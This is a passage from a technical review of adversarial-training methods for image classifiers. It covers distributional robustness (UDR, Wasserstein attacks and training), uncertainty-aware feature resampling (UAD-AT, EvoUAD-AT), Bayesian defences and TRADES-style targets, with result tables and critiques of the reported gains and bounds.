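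In return, the inner problem can become easy. Suppose the transport cost is half the squared distance and the loss has a second derivative of at most 5 in every direction. At $\gamma = 6$, the expression inside the supremum has a second derivative of at most −1, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. PGD on an ordinary network is not guaranteed to find the highest peak. But the peak at $\gamma = 6$ lies close to the clean image, at a distance of at most the slope of the loss at that image divided by $6 - 5$. The guarantee therefore covers what Sinha and colleagues call moderate levels of robustness, and it requires a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU activations do not have.

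Later tests on larger networks were disappointing. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) used the method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the network had 83.7 per cent clean accuracy and 39.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, both lower than their PGD-AT network's. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy to 45.2 per cent, which beat PGD-AT, but clean accuracy fell to 71.6 per cent. At $\gamma = 0.05$, both accuracies were lower than at 0.1.

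### The unified framework

Bui and colleagues' unified distributional robustness (UDR) extends DRO to losses that compare a clean image with an attacked one. Their adversary acts on two copies of each image and its label. Moving the first copy incurs the usual penalty, while moving the second copy or changing the label incurs an infinite one. The loss can therefore refer to both the attacked and the clean image, as TRADES and MART require. MART is a relative of TRADES that weights the comparison between the two images more heavily where the network is unsure of the correct class.

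UDR can assign an infinite transport cost to moving any image further than $\epsilon$. The limit of $\epsilon$ on the average cost then has no effect, because no single image can exceed it. The optimal Lagrange multiplier for that limit is zero, and the adversary finds the worst case for each image separately within its $\epsilon$-ball. The point-wise methods PGD-AT, TRADES and a slightly altered MART are therefore special cases of UDR.

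The trainable version replaces this hard limit with a finite cost. The cost equals the distance moved up to $\epsilon$, and each unit beyond that adds $1/\tau$. On CIFAR-10, $\tau$ is 4/255, so movement beyond $\epsilon$ has about 64 times the cost per unit. In each update, the attack climbs the loss in signed steps and, after every step, pulls the image back by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, with no projection. The trainer then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost over the batch exceeds $\epsilon$ and lowers it otherwise, before updating the weights. Because all images share $\lambda$, the movement of one can affect how far another may move.

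The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at a radius of 8/255. The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 test images for ResNet-18 and all 10,000 for the wide residual network.

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | PGD-200, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Clean, wide | AutoAttack, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.4 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 84.9 | 52.1 |
| UDR-PGD | 86.4 | 48.9 | 44.8 | 84.6 | 53.0 |
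| TRADES | 80.8 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 85.7 | 53.8 |
| UDR-TRADES | 84.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 | 84.9 | 54.5 |
| MART | 81.9 | 53.3 | 48.2 | not reported | not reported |
| UDR-MART | 80.1 | 54.1 | 49.1 | not reported | not reported |

The gain over PGD-AT is 2.3 points on the small network and 0.9 on the wide one so, as with ADT, it shrinks against a better baseline. The small PGD-AT network also had a clean-image term in its loss, which helps explain why its 46.0 per cent is so far below the 53.1 that Rice and colleagues reached with a ResNet-18 and early stopping. On the wide network, UDR-TRADES gains 0.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy, and a larger $\beta$ in ordinary TRADES might have produced a similar trade-off. The largest gain on the wide network was against the original $\ell_2$ version of CW, where UDR raised PGD-AT's accuracy from 40.9 to 47.3 per cent.

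The measured perturbations suggest that budget sharing explains a small part of UDR's gain at most. By the end of training, about 78 per cent of the pixel changes on CIFAR-10 were larger than 8/255, but none exceeded that limit by more than a tenth. An adversary that shared its budget would have made a few very large changes instead. A wider radius does not fully explain the gain either. PGD-AT with a radius of 0.034, the average size of UDR's perturbations, reached 46.7 per cent under PGD, still 2.2 points behind UDR. The soft edge itself remains a possible cause, since it lets the attack keep following the loss where a projection would stop it.

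The role of $\lambda$ is also unclear. Bui and colleagues report that it tends to fall to zero and stay there. When $\lambda$ is zero, nothing pulls an image back toward the ball, and ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel far outside it. This is hard to reconcile with perturbations that stay within a tenth of the limit.

On MNIST the gains at larger radii are large. For networks trained at a radius of 0.3 and attacked with PGD at 0.375, accuracy was 79.2 per cent with UDR-PGD against 6.8 with PGD-AT, and 95.1 with UDR-TRADES against 5.8 with TRADES. But UDR training had no hard projection, so its 40 steps of 0.01 could have moved pixels well past 0.3, and the UDR networks may simply have trained on a larger set of perturbations. The comparison with PGD-AT trained at larger radii covers only CIFAR-10. PGD was also the only attack used at the larger test radii, and it had badly overestimated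 the robustness of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network.

### An attack that shares its budget

All the UDR results come from point-wise attacks, so they cannot show whether a network resists an adversary that shares its budget. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built an attack that does. They start from the first-order effect of a small budget. If image $i$ moves by a small $\ell_\infty$ distance $d_i$ in the best direction, its loss rises by about $d_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the sum of the absolute values in its input gradient. With $p = 2$, the attacker therefore wants to

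$$\text{maximise } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 \le \delta^2.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice makes movement proportional to the gradient:

$$d_i = \delta\,\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}, \qquad \Upsilon = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The average loss then rises by about $\delta\Upsilon$, which is why this approach is called sensitivity analysis. For two images with $g$ equal to 1 and 3, $\Upsilon$ is 2.24. With a budget of eight brightness steps, the first image moves by 3.6 steps and the second by 10.7, which raises the average loss 12 per cent more than moving both by eight. At $p = \infty$ every image moves by the full $\delta$ and the formula reduces to FGSM. The multi-step version, W-PGD, recomputes the gradients after each step and projects the whole test set back into the Wasserstein ball.

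The choice of loss matters more in a distributional attack than in a point-wise one. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy scales with $1 - p_y$, which is 0.02 at a logit gap of 4 in favour of the correct class, 0.5 on the boundary and 0.98 at a gap of −4. The attacker therefore raises the cross-entropy most per unit of budget by perturbing images that the network already misclassifies, which causes no new errors. To avoid this, the attack uses ReDLR, a version of AutoAttack's ratio of logit gaps that becomes constant once an image is misclassified.

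Bai and colleagues attacked networks from RobustBench at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and averaged the results. Accuracy was 57.7 per cent under the point-wise AutoAttack. Under the distributional attack with $p = 2$, it was 61.3 per cent with the cross-entropy, 79.0 with the unmodified ratio and 45.5 with ReDLR. The distributional adversary is the stronger one, so the two figures above 57.7 show that the cross-entropy and the unmodified ratio produced weak attacks. Even 45.5 per cent is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest such attack, because it comes from a single algorithm, and nobody had yet developed an attack comparable to AutoAttack for this threat model.

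The loss may also explain a disagreement about where an attacker should use its budget. In a toy example from Bui and colleagues, points near the boundary move further than usual and distant ones stay put. Bai and colleagues instead expect an effective attacker to barely move the near points and save its budget for the distant ones. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy gains by pushing a point well past the boundary, but one that counts errors, as in the example with distances of 0.2 and 1.6, has no reason to push a point further once it has crossed.

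Sensitivity analysis also gives an estimate of robustness without running an attack. Let $V(0)$ be the average loss on clean images, $V(\delta)$ the worst average loss within the ball of radius $\delta$, and $W(0)$ the average loss on the images that the network misclassifies. For small $\delta$, the network keeps at least about $(W(0)-V(\delta))/(W(0)-V(0))$ of its clean accuracy. For example, if $V(0)=0.5$, $V(\delta)=1.1$ and $W(0)=2.5$, it keeps at least about 70 per cent. Approximating $V(\delta)$ by $V(0) + \delta\Upsilon$ makes the calculation hundreds of times faster than AutoAttack. However, at a radius of 8/255, which most papers use, the estimated lower bound exceeded the measured value for some networks, so it does not certify robustness at that radius.

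### Fine-tuning against the shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the attack into a training method. They keep the form of the TRADES loss, with $\beta = 6$, but let the adversary share a $p = 2$ budget across images. The attack uses ReDLR. The weight update uses cross-entropy instead, because ReDLR gives no gradient on misclassified images and so can't be used to correct them.

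Computing $\Upsilon$ exactly would take a pass over the whole training set after every update, so the method estimates it from a random tenth of the set. Each batch gets a budget of $\delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity computed on the batch. With $\delta = 8/255$, a batch whose value is 25 per cent above the estimate gets a budget of 10/255.

They applied the method to five already trained networks from RobustBench. They either added small noise to all the weights before training or reset the last layer and trained only that layer. Training ran for up to 20 passes over 40,000 of CIFAR-10's original images. The table shows accuracy before and after this training, using the best setting for each network. The point-wise test uses PGD-20 with cross-entropy loss, and the distributional test uses 20 steps of W-PGD with ReDLR loss.

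| Network and extra data | Clean | Point-wise | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, none | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee, none | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal et al., outside photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui et al., 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| Wang et al., 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

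Distributional accuracy rose for every network, by 7.5 and 9.7 points without extra data and by 1.2 to 4.9 points with it. Bai and colleagues say the gain was smaller for networks pre-trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although both such networks in the table used 20 million. Point-wise robustness rose for the two networks without extra data but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, although the abstract describes it as maintained. Clean accuracy fell for all five. Bai and colleagues link the losses to the data, since fine-tuning used only the original images, without the extra ones that had made those three networks strong.

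The trade-off between distributional and point-wise robustness depends on the settings. Retraining only the last layer of the Cui network at a lower learning rate gave 57.5 per cent distributional accuracy and reduced point-wise accuracy by only 0.7 points. On the TRADES network, retraining only the last layer made both kinds of robustness worse.

The point-wise gains for the first two networks suggest that a shared budget might be useful in training even if no attacker has one. But 20 more passes of ordinary TRADES after the same noise might also have helped, and Bai and colleagues do not report that comparison. PGD-20 is also a lenient test, since the original TRADES network scores 57.1 per cent under it and 53.1 per cent under AutoAttack.

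### Would a real attacker share a budget?

Attacks are usually limited to a radius because a larger change would be noticeable or would alter what the picture shows. That reason applies to each image separately, since a person would notice a badly distorted image even if the attacker left a hundred others alone. With $p = 2$ and a budget of 8/255, an attacker who changes one image in 100 may move its pixels by 80/255. One who changes a single image in about 1,000 may replace it with any other picture while keeping the old label, since $(255/8)^2 \approx 1016$. Such extreme cases add little to the error rate, but they show that the ball no longer guarantees correct labels.

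To divide the budget, the attacker would also need to know which images the system will receive, or at least their typical gradients. A shared limit makes more sense if a defender monitors only the average distortion across many inputs, or if the attacker must spend resources on each unit of change.

An attacker who chooses which images to submit seems more realistic than one who trades distortion between images. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the usual radius for each image but lets the attacker submit vulnerable images more often. It weights each attacked image by $e^{-\alpha m}$, where $m$ is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. At $\alpha = 2$, an image with a margin of −0.5 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. This weighting lowers the accuracy of a TRADES network on CIFAR-10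 from 53.4 to 19.8 per cent.

Part of the drop comes from the measure itself, since an attacker who submitted only successful examples would reduce any imperfect network's score to zero. Zeng and colleagues also trained with such weights, which raised the score from 19.8 to 23.6 per cent. But the advantage disappeared when the attack maximised the margin loss instead of the cross-entropy. At $\alpha = 1$, the two networks scored 25.6 and 25.7 per cent under this attack, compared with 33.4 and 36.4 per cent under the original one.

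DRO can also be justified without an attacker. The training images are only a sample, and the true distribution of images lies at some unknown distance from them, so a network that does well on every nearby distribution should also do well on new images. Bai and colleagues derive such guarantees, but the general bound on the distance shrinks only as $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the number of values in each. With 3,072 values, halving the bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. Bai and colleagues cite other work that avoids this dependence on dimension by making stronger assumptions about the data and the network.

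## How do uncertainty-aware methods model many adversarial examples from one?

An uncertainty-aware method attacks an image once, estimates how much the result might have varied, and trains the network on variations drawn from that estimate. UAD-AT, the method of Dong, Qu and colleagues, does this in an intermediate layer, because altering a few hundred feature statistics takes far less computation than repeating the attack. On CIFAR-10, its uncertainty module raises the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by about 1.5 points. Running PGD ten times per image gives about the same gain but takes seven times as long.

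### Four meanings of "uncertainty"

In UAD-AT, uncertainty means the spread among the adversarial features of one image. Had the attack stopped at a different point, it would have produced different features in the network's intermediate layers. In distributionally robust optimisation, the uncertainty is about the data distribution, while in a Bayesian neural network it is about the weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training images, so a Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over them. Uncertainty can also mean a classifier's confidence in its prediction, which MART uses to set how much each image counts.

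Low confidence does not imply a wide spread in a network's predictions. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 attacked versions of an image, its confidence is low but its predictions have no spread. If it gives the correct class 0.99 on half of the versions and 0.01 on the rest, it is confident every time and the spread is large.

*LiBRe* (Deng, 2021) uses a Bayesian network's uncertainty estimates to detect adversarial examples, while UAD-AT uses its estimate only to create training data. UAD-AT's finished classifier is an ordinary network that outputs one set of probabilities and no measure of how much they might vary under attack.

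### Bayesian and probabilistic precursors

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network. Each weight follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Writing $q$ for the distribution over all the weights $w$ and $p(w)$ for a Gaussian prior centred on zero, they solve

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_i \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

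Adv-BNN is still a point-wise method because the attacker looks for a single perturbation of each image, the one that does the most harm on average over the random weights. The trainer then adjusts the means and standard deviations to limit that harm, while the KL term keeps them close to the prior. To classify an image, the network draws 10 to 20 sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities.

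On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.035 (about 8.9/255), Adv-BNN reached 45.4 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1 per cent for ordinary adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. But the attack drew only one new set of weights at each step, so its gradients were noisy. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) replaced each single-sample gradient with an average over several sets of weights.

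Averaging the gradient over several draws of the random weights makes its sign more reliable. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1 and the random weights add noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the correct sign only 58 per cent of the time, while the average of 25 draws has the correct sign 84 per cent of the time. Taking more steps does not solve the problem, because each new step is as noisy as the last. This may be why Liu and colleagues saw little change when they raised the number of steps to 1,000.

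Zimmermann tested the networks on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs. When the attack used averaged gradients, Adv-BNN's accuracy at a radius of 0.035 fell from 37.6 to 30.3 per cent, about the same as the 30.6 per cent for an ordinary adversarially trained network that he had tuned himself. At twice the radius, it fell from 21.1 to 8.6 per cent, below the ordinary network's 10.8. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy was still six points higher. When he retrained it on the stronger attack, it reached 31.2 and 13.4 per cent at the two radii but lost its lead in clean accuracy, and he acknowledges that its small advantage in robustness may come from the choice of settings. The CIFAR-10 result remains unchecked because problems in the published code kept him from testing it.

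*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) also drops the assumption that the weights are fixed during each training step. UAD-AT keeps the weights fixed and adds randomness only to the features and only during training. An attacker targeting the trained network therefore gets exact gradients, so Zimmermann's objection does not apply.

Other probabilistic methods model a distribution over adversarial examples. Zhao, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Adversarial Defense*, use variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution with a simpler one, and train on examples drawn from that approximation. They argue that examples found one at a time cover too small a region to give a robust decision boundary. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Intrinsic Adversarial Robustness Through Probabilistic Training*, vary adversarial examples through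 their feature statistics. UAD-AT builds on this method, called APT in later comparisons, by also estimating how uncertain the statistics are.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes such training in general terms. It treats the adversarial version of each training image as a hidden variable. The goal is to find the distribution over network weights that accounts for all the values this variable could take. This distribution also cannot be computed exactly, so training approximates it. The trained network needs no extra processing to classify an attacked image.

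### How UAD-AT resamples features

UAD-AT first runs ten-step PGD on a training image and passes the attacked image through part of the network. In a ResNet-18, it stops after the second block of layers, where the output has 128 channels, each a grid of activations. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel's activations.

UAD-AT then estimates how much $\mu$ and $\sigma$ could have varied, using eight attacked images that training has already produced. Five come from intermediate steps of the current PGD run and three from earlier passes over the data. If a channel's mean is 1.8 in four of these images and 2.2 in the other four, the spread of that mean is 0.2. Running more attacks would measure the variation directly, but attacks take more compute than any other part of training.

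With $u_\mu$ and $u_\sigma$ for the spreads of the mean and the standard deviation, and $r_\mu$ and $r_\sigma$ for two draws from a standard Gaussian, each activation $f$ becomes

$$f' = (\sigma + u_\sigma r_\sigma)\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu + u_\mu r_\mu.$$

An activation of 3 in a channel with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 lies one standard deviation above the mean. If the spreads are 0.2 for the mean and 0.1 for the standard deviation, two draws of +1 give a new mean of 2.2 and a new standard deviation of 1.1, so the activation becomes $1.1 \times 1 + 2.2 = 3.3$. If both draws are −1, it becomes 2.7.

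All activations in a channel share the same two draws, so resampling changes the channel's overall level and contrast but not its spatial pattern. At this layer, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 normally has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total, and resampling varies only 256 numbers, two per channel. The remaining layers classify the altered features, and training reduces the gap between their prediction and the one for a benign reference, which is the clean image moved one step in the direction that lowers its loss.

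Reusing images takes less computation than repeating the attack, but intermediate steps show how far the statistics moved during one run, which need not match how far apart separate runs end. In the two-pixel example of PGD, the last three points of the run have a standard deviation of about 0.01 in one pixel and 0.02 in the other, while the equally harmful opposite corner is 0.2 away in each. A distribution fitted to that run would almost never reach the other corner. Attacked images from earlier passes can help, because each came from a different random start and an attack on different weights.

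### Is the distribution Gaussian?

Dong, Qu and colleagues assume that the features of one image's adversarial examples follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. To check this, they generated 1,000 PGD examples from each CIFAR-10 image and applied the Shapiro–Wilk test for departures from a normal distribution. They report that 97.4 per cent passed, with an average p-value of 0.51.

A pass means only that the test found no significant departure from normality. Exactly normal samples would pass about 95 per cent of the time at the usual threshold, with an average p-value of 0.5, so the results are compatible with normality. With 1,000 examples, the test should detect strong skew or two well-separated clusters, so the result is evidence against those, but the test could miss milder departures.

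The test also examines each variable separately, whereas a multivariate Gaussian restricts their joint distribution. Suppose one feature is normally distributed with mean zero, and another equals either the first or its negative with equal probability. Each feature is normal, but the pairs lie on two crossing lines. A Gaussian with the same variances and correlation would form a round cloud, most of which contains no real pairs.

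The paper also shows 500 adversarial versions of an image in a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close. The versions cluster together, but t-SNE distorts distances and shapes, so the plot is not enough to confirm that the cluster is Gaussian.

Even if the test had found a perfectly Gaussian distribution, it would not show whether UAD-AT estimates the width correctly, because the test used complete attacks, while UAD-AT estimates the width from intermediate steps and earlier passes. The width may matter more for training than the exact shape. The altered features only need to be useful examples, which they could be even if the Gaussian assumption is wrong.

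### Evolutionary search in EvoUAD-AT

Most random changes to the feature statistics do little harm to the network. EvoUAD-AT, the later revision, therefore searches for the most disruptive changes and trains on those. It searches with an evolution strategy, which samples candidate changes, ranks them and samples the next generation near the best.

Each time it visits an image, EvoUAD-AT draws eight candidates, each a set of 256 offsets to the channel means and standard deviations. It measures each offset in units of that statistic's spread over the current PGD attack, and directs some of the sampling along the path the statistics took during the attack. Offsets to the standard deviation act on its logarithm, so the result is always positive. UAD-AT's formula can give a negative result. For example, a standard deviation of 0.1 with a spread of 0.2 and a draw of −1 would become −0.1, which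 inverts the channel's pattern.

The rest of the network classifies all eight candidates, and EvoUAD-AT ranks them by the KL divergence between the network's predictions on the benign reference and on each candidate. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the reference. A candidate on which it assigns that class 0.4 has a divergence of 0.55, and one on which it assigns 0.7 has a divergence of 0.12.

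However, ranking by divergence can favor a candidate that makes the network more certain of the right answer. A candidate that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a divergence of 0.14, so it ranks above the candidate at 0.7. Ranking by cross-entropy would avoid this problem, which matters most when no candidate causes a large drop in confidence.

The two highest-ranked candidates enter the training loss with weights of 65 and 35 per cent. The next search centres on a weighted average of the best four, with weights of 53, 29, 14 and 4 per cent. If their offsets for one statistic are 1.2, 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5, in rank order, the search for that statistic moves to 0.87. The method also widens or narrows the search according to which candidates succeeded.

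EvoUAD-AT stores these search settings for each image until the next pass over the data. There are 769 numbers per image, which take up about 77 megabytes for the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The method recomputes the statistics with the current weights each time it processes an image, and it does not keep the old adversarial examples.

Over 100 passes, each image gets only 800 candidates to search 256 dimensions, and the network that ranks them keeps changing. Much of any benefit may therefore come from choosing the best two of eight random candidates, with the memory adding little. Testing a version that selects candidates the same way but resets the settings after each visit would show how much the memory contributes.

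### What the probability bound covers

The revision includes a bound on how often the network misclassifies the altered features. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.9 on the benign reference. If it misclassifies a candidate, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5 there, so the divergence between the two predictions is at least

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

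If the average divergence over a distribution of candidates is 0.09, at most about a quarter of them can be errors, because a larger share of errors, at 0.37 each, would push the average higher.

The theorem extends this argument to every distribution that is nowhere more than four times as dense as the search distribution. Since it estimates the average from only a few candidates, it has to add an error term,

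$$e = \tilde{w}_1 F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(2/q)}{2}},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $\tilde{w}_1$ the weight of the best one, $F_{\max}$ an upper limit on the divergence and $q$ the allowed chance that the bound fails.

At the published settings, this term makes the bound useless. With eight candidates, a top weight of 0.65 and $q = 0.05$, it equals 2.5 times $F_{\max}$. If the network can misclassify any candidate, $F_{\max}$ is at least 0.37. Dividing the error term by 0.37 then gives an upper bound of 2.5 on the error probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Raising $q$, the allowed chance of failure, does not help because the term stays above $F_{\max}$ for every $q$ below 1. Drawing more candidates would help only if the method also spread the weight over more of them. With 1,000 candidates and equal weight on the best 250, the term would fall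 to 0.17 times $F_{\max}$.

The theorem also shows that, on average, the selected candidates' weighted divergence lies between the mean over the search distribution and the highest mean over all distributions within a certain KL divergence of a standard Gaussian. At the published settings, that KL limit is about 99,000, which would allow the whole Gaussian to shift by 445 units, while a typical draw lies only 16 units from the centre. The upper bound is therefore little different from the worst candidate anywhere in the search region.

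Even a tighter bound would apply to altered features, which may not correspond to any permitted image. ResNet blocks normally end with a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. Suppose an activation is 0 in the earlier channel, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the mean falls to 1.8 and the standard deviation rises to 1.1, the activation becomes $1.1 \times (-2) + 1.8 = -0.4$. No image, even one outside the 8/255 ball, can produce that value at that layer. Dong and colleagues' ADT avoids this problem because it perturbs pixels directly.

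A permitted perturbation can also change the spatial pattern within a channel, which resampling never does. The bound could therefore hold while an ordinary attack on the pixels still succeeded. Training on altered features may still help against real attacks, but only tests with real attacks can show whether it does.

### Which part of the model helps?

The table compares ways of modelling the adversary on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, each added to TRADES without the other parts of UAD-AT. The first "random" row uses feature statistics drawn from a standard Gaussian. The next two rows keep the unit covariance but centre the Gaussian on the mean of the clean or the attacked image.

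| Adversary model | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarial example (TRADES) | 48.88 | 2.58 |
| Random, centred on zero | 43.29 | not reported |
| Random, centred on the clean image's mean | 45.62 | not reported |
| Random, centred on the attacked image's mean | 47.86 | not reported |
| Spread from intermediate steps only | 49.03 | not reported |
| Spread from earlier passes only | 49.19 | not reported |
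| Full module, UAD-AT | 50.35 | 3.08 |
| Ten PGD restarts | 50.43 | 21.99 |
| Evolutionary module, EvoUAD-AT | 50.49 | 3.20 |

Variety alone does not help, since all three random versions score 1.0 to 5.6 points below TRADES. Centring the noise on the attacked image recovers most of the lost points, and fitting the size of the noise as well raises the score above that of TRADES.

However, unit noise may be too large, so the comparison does not show that the noise size has to be estimated separately for each image and channel. In the worked example the spreads were 0.2 and 0.1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be five to ten times as strong. A fairer control would use one fixed, smaller noise level for all images, tuned as carefully as the rest of the method. If that control also reached about 50.4 per cent, the gain would come from mild feature noise rather than from modelling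 uncertainty.

The revision's table includes the two single-source rows even though EvoUAD-AT no longer reuses old adversarial examples, so the rows presumably describe UAD-AT's original sources. Each source alone gains only 0.2 to 0.3 points over TRADES, while the two together gain about 1.5. Having more samples may explain part of this, since the earlier results for PGD restarts suggest that eight restarts would give about 50.2 per cent. The three images from earlier passes do about as well as three restarts, but the five intermediate steps do worse than five restarts, as expected for points along a single run.

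The clearest result is the time saved. UAD-AT's module comes within 0.1 points of ten restarts and adds only half a minute per pass to TRADES. The exact overhead is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists TRADES alone at 3.28 minutes, longer than the 3.08 minutes given here for TRADES with the module. But this discrepancy is much smaller than the time saved, since ten restarts take 21.99 minutes.

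The evolutionary version shows no clear improvement over the original module. Its score of 50.49 per cent is 0.14 points higher, but it scored 50.41 in the timed comparison, which reduces the lead to 0.06. Repeated runs of ADT varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points under PGD-100, so differences this small could easily be chance. The search may still help in combination with the alignment losses, but testing this would require a comparison in which only the module changes.

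The choice of layer matters more. With the full EvoUAD-AT method, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.83 per cent when the module altered features after the first block, 52.02 after the second, 51.30 after the third, 51.21 after the fourth and 51.64 at the penultimate layer. The best and worst layers differ by 1.2 points, nearly as much as the module's gain over TRADES. Dong, Qu and colleagues use the second block, so if they chose it from these test results, 52.02 per cent is a slight overestimate.

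## What does matching distributions add to matching predictions?

TRADES matches only two sets of class probabilities, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image. A distribution-matching loss compares more, such as random variations of both images or the means and spreads of their features. In UAD-AT, the most consistent benefit of distribution matching is a gain of about one percentage point in clean accuracy, and much of that may come from choosing a better target than the clean image. Feature scattering, which relied more on comparing whole distributions, proved less robust than PGD-AT under stronger attacks.

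### Two faults in the TRADES target

Dong, Qu and colleagues argue against using the clean image as a target because, as already noted, the network may misclassify it. They also argue that a fixed target requires local invariance, meaning the same probabilities everywhere in the perturbation ball, and that this worsens the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They take this second criticism from Pang and colleagues (2022).

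In TRADES, both the cross-entropy term and the penalty act on the clean prediction. The cross-entropy term should correct it as training goes on, which is a possible reply to the first objection. But the penalty also pulls it towards the adversarial prediction, because moving either prediction towards the other lowers the divergence. The table shows both effects for two classes and $\beta = 6$. Each "push" is the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the two logits, with its sign chosen so that positive values move the prediction towards the correct class.

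| Correct-class probability, clean / attacked | Push on clean image from cross-entropy | Push on clean image from penalty | Net push on clean image | Push on attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.2 | +0.70 | −0.68 | +0.02 | +0.60 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 | +0.20 | −0.94 | −0.74 | +1.20 |

In the first row, the network misclassifies the clean image, and the penalty cancels nearly all of the correction. The attacked prediction climbs towards 0.3, which is still wrong. In the second row, the clean prediction is right, but the penalty lowers its confidence to bring it closer to the attacked one. This is how demanding invariance can cost clean accuracy. (The two predictions share the same weights, so actual updates mix these pushes.)

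Invariance can also conflict with the data. If 80 per cent of people would call an image a cat, but only 60 per cent would after a small change, TRADES still penalizes a network that predicts exactly those proportions. This is less of a concern for photographs at a radius of 8/255, because people's answers should hardly change.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, question whether a network should have to put an attacked image in the same class as the original. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods, including PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. For more than 80 per cent of test images, the attack fooled either all four networks or none of them, and up to 40 per cent of attacked images always succeeded. Their method adds a dummy class for each original class, where the network can place hard attacked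 images, and converts the dummy class back to the original at the end. However, four networks with the same architecture and training images would probably share many failures anyway. The overlap shows that some images are hard for all four methods, but the same-class requirement may not be the cause.

### From inverse adversaries to the benign reference

One way to get a better target is to use an inverse adversary, an image within a small radius of the clean one that is altered to lower the loss instead of raising it as an attack would. Salman and colleagues had earlier described such images as a way to help vision systems cope with corrupted input. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) used them as targets for adversarial training.

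To show the fault in TRADES, they split test images into an easier and a harder half. As the attack grew stronger, an adversarially trained network lost accuracy faster on the harder half. They concluded that aligning two misclassified images may be useless or harmful. But images close to the decision boundary would show the same pattern under any training method, so the result does not show that the alignment caused the faster loss.

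Their method, universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT), minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\, y\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(t)}\,\|\,f_\theta(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the attacked image and $p^{(t)}$ is the network's prediction on the inverse adversary at pass $t$. After the early part of training, UIAT averages this prediction with those from previous passes to reduce noise.

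Computing a separate inverse adversary for every image would take almost as long as the attack itself. UIAT therefore keeps one perturbation per class (ten for CIFAR-10) and updates each with a single gradient step per batch. Adding the cat perturbation, for example, should raise the network's probability of "cat" for most cat images. An even faster version computes the targets during one pass over the data and reuses them for the rest of training.

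Dong, Qu and colleagues later compared UIAT with TRADES on a ResNet-18. All figures are percentages, at a radius of 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, TRADES | Clean, UIAT | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, UIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| SVHN | 90.6 | 93.3 | 52.6 | 52.5 |

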